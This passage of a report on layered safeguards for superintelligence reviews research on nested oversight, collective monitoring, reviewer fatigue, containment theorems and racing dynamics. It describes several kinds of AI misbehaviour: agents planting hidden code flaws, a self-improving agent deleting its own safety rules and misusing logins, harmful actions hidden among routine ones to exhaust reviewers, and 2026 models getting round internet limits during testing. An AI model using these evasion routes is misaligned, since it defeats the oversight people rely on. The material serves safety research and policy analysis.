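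In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where overseers gain more from intelligence than opponents do, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the best number rises from one to two at moderate gaps and then returns to one, because the opponent's skill grows faster than the overseer's and eventually overtakes it. Past that point, a single step is the best option, but it will probably fail.

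Engels and colleagues suggest choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from intelligence than its opponent does. This choice seems to matter more than the number of steps, because no number of steps made Backdoor Code work well at a gap of 400, and a developer could change the kind of check more easily than it could reduce the gap.

### How far to trust the figures

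Most of the games took place between February and April 2025. The strongest of the 14 models was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026. The models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so no two of them were 400 points apart. The percentages in the table are extrapolations, and applying them to a superintelligence would mean extrapolating much further.

Engels and colleagues instructed models to play the overseer's opponent, partly because they couldn't retrain companies' private models to act against it. A system with its own reasons to get past an overseer might try harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that they left it out. Stronger models were better at producing a working flaw in Backdoor Code but no better at hiding it from the overseer. If later models are better at hiding flaws, the opponent's slope would now be steeper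 than Engels and colleagues measured.

Only single steps were tested, so the estimate for the whole chain assumes that the steps are independent. In Case A, each of the two steps succeeds 43 per cent of the time, so both succeed 18 per cent of the time. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 43 per cent of the time. Shared failures make a set of barriers less reliable, but they make a chain more likely to succeed, because a chain fails whether one step fails or both do. A more worrying possibility is the opposite kind of dependence, in which an overseer passes its own check with small faults that make it worse at the next one. The chance of success could then be well below 18 per cent.

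Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic contests will let researchers estimate the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence, which they call the Compton constant. The name comes from a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues put the chance of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. For a six-step chain to fail that rarely at a general gap of 1,000, each overseer could lose to an equally intelligent opponent only about once in 500,000 contests, which is far less often than in any of the four games.

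*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used lie detectors to choose which answers expensive reviewers should read. It tested the method on larger models than before and reported "favorable scaling". That is encouraging for a single oversight step, but the study didn't test whether one checked system can check the next.

### Trusting the overseer

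The mathematics assumes that a system can be trusted once it has passed its check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a core research gap, because nobody has verified that the overseeing AIs are aligned. It also proposes research to estimate the chance that several control methods will succeed together.

AI systems can also weaken a check by helping to build it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model can't secretly work against its developers. The paper points out that AI systems may contribute to the code, monitors and logs that later oversee AI. The oversight would then no longer be independent, and a misaligned system could attack it. In a chain of oversight steps, one misaligned system could weaken steps above it that it never takes part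 in.

Nested oversight may also be some way from practical use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company deploying protocols of this general kind, which are designed to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

### Several weak overseers at once

Overseers can also work in parallel. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) describes Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that holds an agent's violations near a rate the operator chooses.

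The agent proposes several actions and scores each for usefulness. One of them is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Each overseer then scores all the actions, and the system adds up how far each action's scores differ from the default's. It carries out the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × total difference from the default

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system adjusts λ:

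new λ = old λ + η × (violation − α)

α is the target rate, η sets the size of the adjustment, and violation is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. With a target of 10 per cent and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.03. Nine harmless actions cancel one violation, so λ settles only when about one action in ten is a violation. If violations are more frequent than that, λ keeps rising until the system falls back on the default.

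Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate ends up at or below the target whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the default action is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that the system receives information about violations.

The method was tested on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, with different amounts of effort, and on about half of the problems it was secretly told to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each fix, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The default was the fix that took the least effort.

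| Setting | Fixes with the planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

In a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with human labels for unethical choices, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent without oversight and 10.9 per cent with oversight set to a target of 10 per cent.

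The number of overseers mattered surprisingly little. In a version with GPT-5.4 as the agent and a smaller GPT-5.4 model as overseer, one overseer held violations to 12.2 per cent against a target of 10 per cent, and ten held them to 9.7 per cent. Adjusting λ provides most of the control over violations, and extra overseers make that control more precise. The probability models require figures for how often safeguards fail and how often they fail together. Calibrated Collective Oversight needs neither figure, because λ rises to make up for whatever the overseers miss.

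Poor overseers still make the agent less useful. If they can barely tell a harmful action from the default, λ must be so high that the agent does little except the default. Even with ten overseers and a 10 per cent target, the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and only slightly more than the default alone.

The method's main weakness for a superintelligence is that λ rises only after a violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. A system could also behave well until λ had fallen to its lowest level, then take the one harmful action that served its goal. The long-run rate would stay on target, but that wouldn't help if the harm were irreversible.

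### Whether any check could be perfect

These methods all leave some chance of failure, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that every method must. Their proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

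Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether running a given program would harm people. If we add a harmful action that happens only after any other program finishes, the combined program harms people if and only if the original program finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved this impossible, so no such checker can exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can, on input as complex as the state of the world. A perfect check on it would have to work perfectly on all programs, so they conclude that nobody can guarantee to contain it. They accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero, so the theorem rules out only a risk threshold of exactly zero. It doesn't show that a threshold of one in a million is impossible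 to meet, or that one more safeguard would be useless.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, although the theorem covers it. CSER adds that people could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs yet is better than humans at every task they routinely face.

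The two sides disagree about whether such a restricted system could be useful enough. Alfonseca and colleagues think that formal verification, which proves that a program has a stated property, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that a system restricted in this way could help with epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that real problems aren't arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require a system that runs arbitrary programs. CSER seems right about what the theorem proves, but also accepts that a complex AI could be unpredictable in practice.

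*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes making safety part of a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. In its simplest example, a judge program checks each output against a definition of acceptable behaviour before release and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. If the system always finishes its work, every output it releases meets that definition, however intelligent the system is. An agent that runs in a loop might never finish, so the paper also proposes limiting how many steps it can take.

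This avoids the theorem, but somebody has to write the definition, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main difficulty in practice. If the output is a new drug design, the judge program has to determine whether the drug is safe, and people may be no better at specifying what makes a drug safe than at checking its safety themselves.

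## When an extra safeguard makes a system less safe

An extra safeguard can make a system less safe by changing how people run the existing ones. It may give them an excuse to drop an old safeguard, or send them more alarms than they can attend to. In the beta-factor model, an extra barrier at worst has no effect, because the other safeguards are assumed to keep working as they did before.

### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

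If a house has a smoke alarm in every room, one may be broken for years without anyone noticing, because another always goes off when the toast burns. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) measured the same effect in AI agents that improve themselves. Each agent consists of a fixed model and a harness, which is the text of instructions, notes and rules around the model. The agent proposes changes to its harness, and an automatic check called an acceptance gate tests the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. The simplest gate keeps the new version if it solves more tasks. The safety rules are part of the harness, so the agent can delete them too.

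In one of their two test environments, the agent did jobs in apps such as Gmail, using notes that contained login details. In the dangerous tasks, the note for the app held another user's working login. Four written safeguards were meant to keep the agent from using it:

- Owner label: each note names the user it belongs to.
- Matching rule: the agent may use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own.
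- Account check: after logging in, the agent checks whose account it is in.
- Caution rule: the agent may use only the requester's logins.

So and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the four safeguards, including none, on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With no safeguards, the agent misused a login in 69 per cent of dangerous runs. Used alone, the owner label cut that rate to zero, the matching rule to about 1 per cent, the caution rule to 17 per cent and the account check to 42 per cent. They called a combination protected if the rate was 5 per cent or less.

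The margin of a protected set is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal takes it out of that range. The full set has a margin of two. Removing any one safeguard leaves it protected, but removing both the owner label and the matching rule raises misuse to 5.8 per cent, just outside the range.

So and colleagues then ran 411 self-improvement loops. In 393 of them, each round proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard, and the gate decided whether to allow it. One of these loops used a stricter gate, which also rejected any change that caused new harm on the dangerous tasks in its batch. This gate detected no new harm in three deletions in a row and accepted them all, leaving only the matching rule and a margin of one. After these deletions, DeepSeek misused logins in 2.5 per cent of runs. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, did so in 57.5 per cent, up from none with all four safeguards.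 DeepSeek could rely on either the owner label or the matching rule, while Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the label.

The gate missed this because each batch of 40 tasks included only about four dangerous ones. If a deletion leaves misuse at 5 per cent or less, four dangerous runs have at most a 19 per cent chance of showing any. When the gate tested each new version on 120 dangerous runs, all six loops stayed protected, but five ended with a margin of one. In a variant where each safeguard blocked a different danger, the same test caught every deletion, because no other safeguard blocked the danger that the deleted one had. Overlap makes a set of safeguards robust, but it also means that a test of the whole set can't show that one is missing.

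A larger batch of tasks can even make matters worse. Some gates accept a change only if the improvement is statistically significant, which blocks most safeguard deletions that would otherwise pass by luck. But some safeguards do lower the success rate. In the other environment, a simulated computer operations service, one rule tells the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, and the task fails if the owner doesn't answer. Suppose the rule causes 15 per cent of tasks to fail. That is about three tasks in a batch of 20 and six in a batch of 40. The test requires at least five tasks that only the new version solves, so a change that removes the rule usually fails in the small batch and often passes in the large one. At that failure rate, all six loops stayed protected with batches of 20 but lost their protection with batches of 40.

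With batches of 120 tasks, the gate let through the deletion of a rule with only 3 per cent overhead in five of six loops. Those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60, so the five-in-six figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. A larger batch measures the benefit of deleting a safeguard more precisely, but the gate still doesn't measure what the safeguard would have prevented if another had failed.

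One of two remedies that preserved more of the depth was to freeze the safety text and let the agent rewrite everything else. Four loops that did this kept all their safety rules, solved more tasks than the other freely rewritten harnesses, and had a misuse rate of about 2 per cent under Qwen3-30B. But someone has to know which text to freeze, and in one loop the agent added a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks.

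The other remedy was to test each new version with each safeguard removed in turn, and accept it only if it stayed protected every time. None of six loops lost protection under this test, compared with five of six under the simplest gate, and misuse under Qwen3-30B was 4 per cent instead of 48. The average margin still fell from 2 to 1.33, partly because 30 runs per test were sometimes too few to reveal a weakness. Where the safeguards hindered the task, keeping them lowered task success by 35 percentage points.

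So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions in advance, although they had already seen related results for some. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. The failure rate is high, and only seven of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held. But none of the misses reversed a claim, so the directions of the effects are more trustworthy than their sizes.

The strongest objection to the experiment is that people usually replace a model with a stronger one, and two stronger models misused logins in at most 5 per cent of runs with the same reduced harness. The safeguards were also written rules for a model that was willing to follow them, so the experiment provides little evidence about containing a hostile system.

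The loss stays hidden in the same way regardless of either point. A company that judged each safeguard separately by how many incidents it had prevented could find every one of them useless, and competition would give it a reason to remove them. The second remedy would also be dangerous with a superintelligence, because it means switching off a safeguard to see whether the others hold.

### Reviewers who run out of attention

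Any safeguard that asks a person for a decision uses some of that person's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the consequences for an AI agent that writes and runs code. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest wait for a human reviewer.

Turan assumed that the reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review would lower reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would be 60 per cent reliable by the 45th review and 20 per cent reliable from the 65th. Turan applied this model to 125 actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge, of which 83 counted as dangerous.

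| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer is less safe than sending about two-thirds of them, because the guard's mistakes on the remaining third do less damage than the extra mistakes an exhausted reviewer would make.

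This is a simulation, not a study of people. As Turan points out, the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The high percentages also reflect a guard that judged these 125 actions poorly. The model offers a way to check whether a new alarm is worth its demands on the reviewer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor catches 80 per cent of dangerous actions and sends 25 alerts a day to a reviewer who can handle 25. The reviewer reads them all carefully, so 20 per cent of dangerous actions get through. Now add a second monitor that catches everything the first one misses but raises 40 more alerts a day, nearly all of them false. By Turan's formula, the reviewer would miss about 25 per cent of dangerous alerts if they were spread evenly through the day, so more dangerous actions would get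 through than with one monitor.

An attacker can try to get a harmful action past a reviewer by hiding it among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, this attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 routine actions. When a guard sent only 26 per cent, no attack succeeded until there had been about 100 routine actions, and after that the guard's advantage shrank. A superintelligence wouldn't need an outside attacker, because it could propose the routine actions itself and wait.

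Hiring more reviewers might work for a slow system that takes a few important actions. In Turan's model, five people who reviewed 25 actions each would never tire, so the best policy would be to send them everything. On the same assumptions, a system that took a million actions a day would need 40,000 reviewers, and each of them would know that thousands of others were also checking.

### More guards and less security

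After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards around nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire, because adding people or parts as backups can reduce safety in three ways. An extra component can cause a failure that brings down the whole system, people can do less because they expect others to do the job, and they can take bigger risks because they feel protected.

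Aircraft engines illustrate the first danger. A plane with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, hiring more guards raises the chance that one of them works for the attackers. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

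A small change to the independent model captures this. Let p be the chance that a barrier fails to stop the harm, and let x be the chance that the barrier itself causes it. With n barriers,

risk ≈ pⁿ + nx

Adding a barrier to n existing ones removes pⁿ(1 − p) from the risk and adds x, so it makes the system safer only while pⁿ(1 − p) is greater than x. If each barrier has a one in ten chance of failing (p) and adds a one in a thousand risk of its own (x), two barriers give a total risk of 0.012 and three give 0.004. A fourth raises the risk slightly, to 0.0041, and ten give about 0.01, nearly as much as two. If barriers only share failures, risk levels off as their number grows, but if each also brings its own danger, there is a best number beyond which adding more raises the risk. AI safeguards can bring their own danger, since a monitor needs access to a system's work and perhaps the power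 to interrupt it, and anyone who takes over the monitor gains the same access and power.

Sagan's second danger is social shirking. Experiments on bystanders have found that people are less likely to help when others are present. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard stops an attack 75 per cent of the time, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Sagan's conclusion that extra guards can reduce security depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for every guard added. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack under each assumption.

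| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The best number of guards is two in Sagan's version and five in Bunn's first alternative. In the last column, every added guard helps, though there is little left to gain after the fourth. Bunn thought the subtraction implausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and the people running them evidently don't believe that six guards are worthless. But no public data could settle which curve was right.

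Bunn also gave reasons why more guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also require two people for any critical task, which limits what a traitor can do alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, but one among 20 probably wouldn't be. In the formula, x can fall as n rises if the extra people check one another.

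But Bunn also described dangers that Sagan had left out. A facility that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing staff or cut background checks. Interviews with guards suggested that both had happened at some plants after 2001.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's ideas on a computer in *How a System Backfires*. When officials in the model hired more guards without expanding their ability to supervise them, security rose at first, then fell before reaching the target because more infiltrators got in. Officials responded by hiring still more guards, which made the problem worse. Shirking also wasted effort and worsened the infiltration. Overconfidence didn't cause this reversal by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to one. These results show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but they aren't evidence about how real guard forces behave.

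Sagan didn't recommend against hiring guards, and Bunn mainly proposed finding out what extra guards achieve. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with harmless weapons, and Bunn suggested using these attacks to compare guard forces of different sizes. AI developers could run a similar test by having people attack a system protected by two, four and six safeguards, with the same reviewers handling all the alarms. They could test only systems weaker than a superintelligence, but the results would show whether reviewers put in less effort or get tired as safeguards are added.

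### The climber and the chalk

Sagan worried that protection makes people bolder. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turned a related worry into an argument against AI safeguards in general. Cappelen and Hawthorne also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't stop her from falling eventually, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has the same structure:

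- A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. By failure they mean an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safeguards raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone it.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

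The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't add safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues call this highly implausible and offer the argument as a puzzle, but they think it is surprisingly hard to answer. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. In one, optimists deny that failure is certain, because safeguards might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard has some fallible part, a point *AI Survival Stories* also makes about oversight. They add that causing damage takes no precision, while safeguards get harder to improve as they approach perfection, just as a dart player may find the bullseye more than ten times as hard to hit as the board.

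However, a safeguard can be worth adding even if it isn't perfect. Suppose it makes the eventual failure ten times as destructive but reduces the chance of that failure from certainty to one in 20. Expected damage falls by half. The argument that safeguards do harm by making the eventual failure worse works only if failure is certain, or so nearly certain that safeguards delay it without making it much less likely.

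Others accept that failure will come but want to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that some losses are permanent. They add that such measures can also change when failure happens, which can matter even if the average date stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure that is certain to come in year five does 25 units of damage, while an equal chance of failure in year one or year nine does 41 on average. They concede that some measures both prevent and soften a fall, and that these could be a good idea. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber go higher and also let her slow her fall.

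A third group considers what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack is then 15 times as deadly. They argue that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and an early one might frighten people into preventing them. They also suggest that an apparently safe technology attracts more money, which could bring the final disaster closer.

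So the argument depends heavily on what people do after an early disaster. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but developers would keep their models and what they had learned. Unless a government or the developers themselves stopped the work, the next failure would involve a system about as capable as the first, or more capable. The escapes from testing in the summer of 2026 led developers to tighten restrictions, but the developers went on to build more capable systems. Those incidents were far below the 10,000-death threshold, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to a catastrophe. Relying on a catastrophe to make people more careful would also mean accepting at least 10,000 deaths for a benefit that might not follow.

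The argument is stronger against some safeguards than others. Training that makes a model reliable enough to sell lets a company move on to a more powerful one, much as chalk lets a climber go higher. A limit on how capable a model may become restrains the company instead. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. For a superintelligence, it is therefore important to ask whether having a proposed safeguard would lead people to build a more dangerous system.

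### When one strong layer is better than several

The dangers so far come from adding safeguards to a set that otherwise stays the same. With a fixed budget, adding a layer also means weakening something else. The blog post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) examines when this trade-off isn't worthwhile. A commenter objected that safety engineers don't see defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, and that they add barriers because even a great one can fail. OscarD replied that limited resources force the choice anyway.

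Simple arithmetic gives a starting point. Suppose each unit of spending halves a layer's failure rate. Ten units spent on one layer leave a failure rate of one in 1,024. Five units on each of two independent layers leave one in 32 for each, and again one in 1,024 for both together. On these assumptions it makes no difference how a designer divides the money, so the choice depends on how reality departs from them. Concentrating on one layer is better under any of these conditions, if nothing else outweighs it:

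- The layers share failures. If one in ten of each layer's failures hits both, the two five-unit layers fail together about one time in 255, which is four times as often as the single strong layer.
- The opponent can defeat anything below a certain strength. OscarD's example is a government's hackers, who can use unknown software flaws to get through any number of consumer-grade defences. If a superintelligence could beat every layer with less than eight units behind it, two layers of five would be worthless and one of ten might hold.
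- A layer needs a large investment before it works at all. A team with one researcher may achieve more by finishing one safeguard than by starting three.
- One kind of protection is much cheaper for what it achieves. OscarD suggests that faster vaccine approval might have been a better use of effort early in the Covid pandemic than many of the other measures.
- The extra layers get in each other's way. They may compete for the same reviewers, open new routes for an attacker, or make the whole arrangement too complicated for anyone to check.

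Several of these conditions probably apply to a superintelligence, especially the opponent's ability to defeat weak layers. Another commenter on OscarD's post wrote that six children standing in a line in front of a tank are not defence in depth.

Diminishing returns favour spreading the money across layers. Suppose the first five units of money spent on a layer each halve its failure rate, but every later unit cuts it by only a tenth. Spending ten units on one layer then gives a failure rate of about one in 54. Spending five on each of two layers gives about one in 255, nearly five times lower, even though the layers share a tenth of their failures.

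OscarD would rather have one strong argument that a superintelligence is safe, with steps that are easy to check, than many vaguer ones, but accepts that any such argument might contain an unnoticed mistake. If there is a one in 100 chance that the argument for a strong safeguard is wrong and the safeguard is useless, spending more on it leaves the risk at about one in 100. Even a weak second safeguard would then do more good, as long as its failures are unrelated to those of the first.

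## What safeguards cost in capability, and who bears the cost

A safeguard can work and still not be worth using if its drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. These drawbacks, called the safety tax, include lost performance, added expense, delay and forgone benefits, and different people bear each part.

### Who pays for a safeguard

Users are the first to lose when safeguards reduce a system's performance. For example, oversight roughly halved the number of software problems that Overman and Bayati's agent solved. The developer also loses business if customers then move to a less careful rival.

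Most of the money spent on safeguards goes on computing. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use, and estimated that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored work needs. Even if OpenAI monitored every job on a cluster, monitoring would take a sixth of the total computing, not the fifth reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company spokesperson said that customers wouldn't pay for it directly, which leaves OpenAI and its investors to pay.

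The same monitoring also causes delay. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that set it off. Delay makes a developer fall behind its competitors, and everyone else goes without the system's benefits in the meantime. Those benefits could include new medicines, so some patients would die before a treatment arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day.

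### When another layer is worth its cost

Suppose that a failure would cause a loss L and that each layer costs c, in the same units. A designer should add a layer as long as

fall in risk × L > c

In the beta-factor model, where b is the share of failures common to all layers, adding a layer to n existing layers lowers the risk by ((1 − b)p)ⁿ × (1 − (1 − b)p). The table uses p = 0.1 and b = 0.1.

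| Layer added | Fall in risk | Saving if the loss is 1,000 | Saving if the loss is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.0819 | 82 | 8,190 |
| Third | 0.0074 | 7.4 | 737 |
| Fourth | 0.00066 | 0.7 | 66 |
| Fifth | 0.00006 | 0.06 | 6.0 |
| Sixth | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

If each layer costs 5, a loss of 1,000 justifies three layers, a loss of 100,000 justifies five, and a loss of ten million justifies only six. The loss has to grow about elevenfold to justify each further layer.

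Making the layers less alike saves much more than adding another. With five layers and a loss of 100,000, halving b to 0.05 saves about 500, while a sixth layer would save about 0.5. Halving b would be worth doing even at nearly a hundred times the price of a layer. The money might pay for separate administrators for the monitor and the off switch, or for a monitor built from another company's model. The advantage is much smaller when less is at stake. With three layers and a loss of 1,000, halving b saves 4.9, slightly less than one layer costs.

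The rule can be used to decide when to stop adding layers, but deciding whether to build the system also requires comparing the remaining risk with what the system is worth. Suppose each layer fails nine times in ten and nine in ten of those failures are shared. Each added layer then lowers the risk by as much as in the table, because (1 − b)p is still 0.09, and the rule again gives five layers for a loss of 100,000. But the remaining risk is 81 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

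A developer may also apply the rule to its own loss instead of the world's. If a disaster would cost the world 100,000 but the company only 1,000, because a bankrupt company can't lose more than it has, the company will stop at three layers when five would be best for the world. Halving the shared failures of those three layers would cut the company's expected loss by 4.9 and the world's by about 490. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sees "huge externalities" (costs that fall on others) in what AI companies do and raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

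### Racing to be first

Competition gives a developer another reason to stop adding safeguards early. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

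Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the losing teams, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its safety level alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

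s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all of these cases except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

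Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions.

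The teams would all do better if they could agree on total safety. With five teams, full enmity and no information, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and can expect a payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five kept to total safety. But any one team could then gain by cutting its precautions slightly, so the agreement would need enforcing.

This model is simplified, and it makes the strong assumption that every bit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. A newer model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), has a bleaker result, in which competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. When a disaster would hit everyone, a company that holds back is still exposed if a rival goes ahead, so a larger disaster doesn't give it much more reason to wait.

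*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the racer's own risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than it appears to. People who favour racing instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a developer who slows down to add safeguards may be acting in its own interest. Whether a developer accepts this probably depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is.

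### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work twice in 2026. In August, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the second pause to an agent that got round limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government sites over the summer.

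These pauses show that a leading developer will accept some delay when its safeguards fall short. But both followed incidents, and the August hold on the largest run lasted only weeks. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

Anthropic moved the other way in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues found for public information, in which the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. It also makes the company least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when the danger is highest in their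 model.

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators delay a company little compared with a slowdown, and the two steps that would slow it down depend on others joining in.

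Three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. He also asked for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when to slow down. Under the race model, one would expect this from a company that wants to be careful without falling behind.

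### How much risk growth could justify

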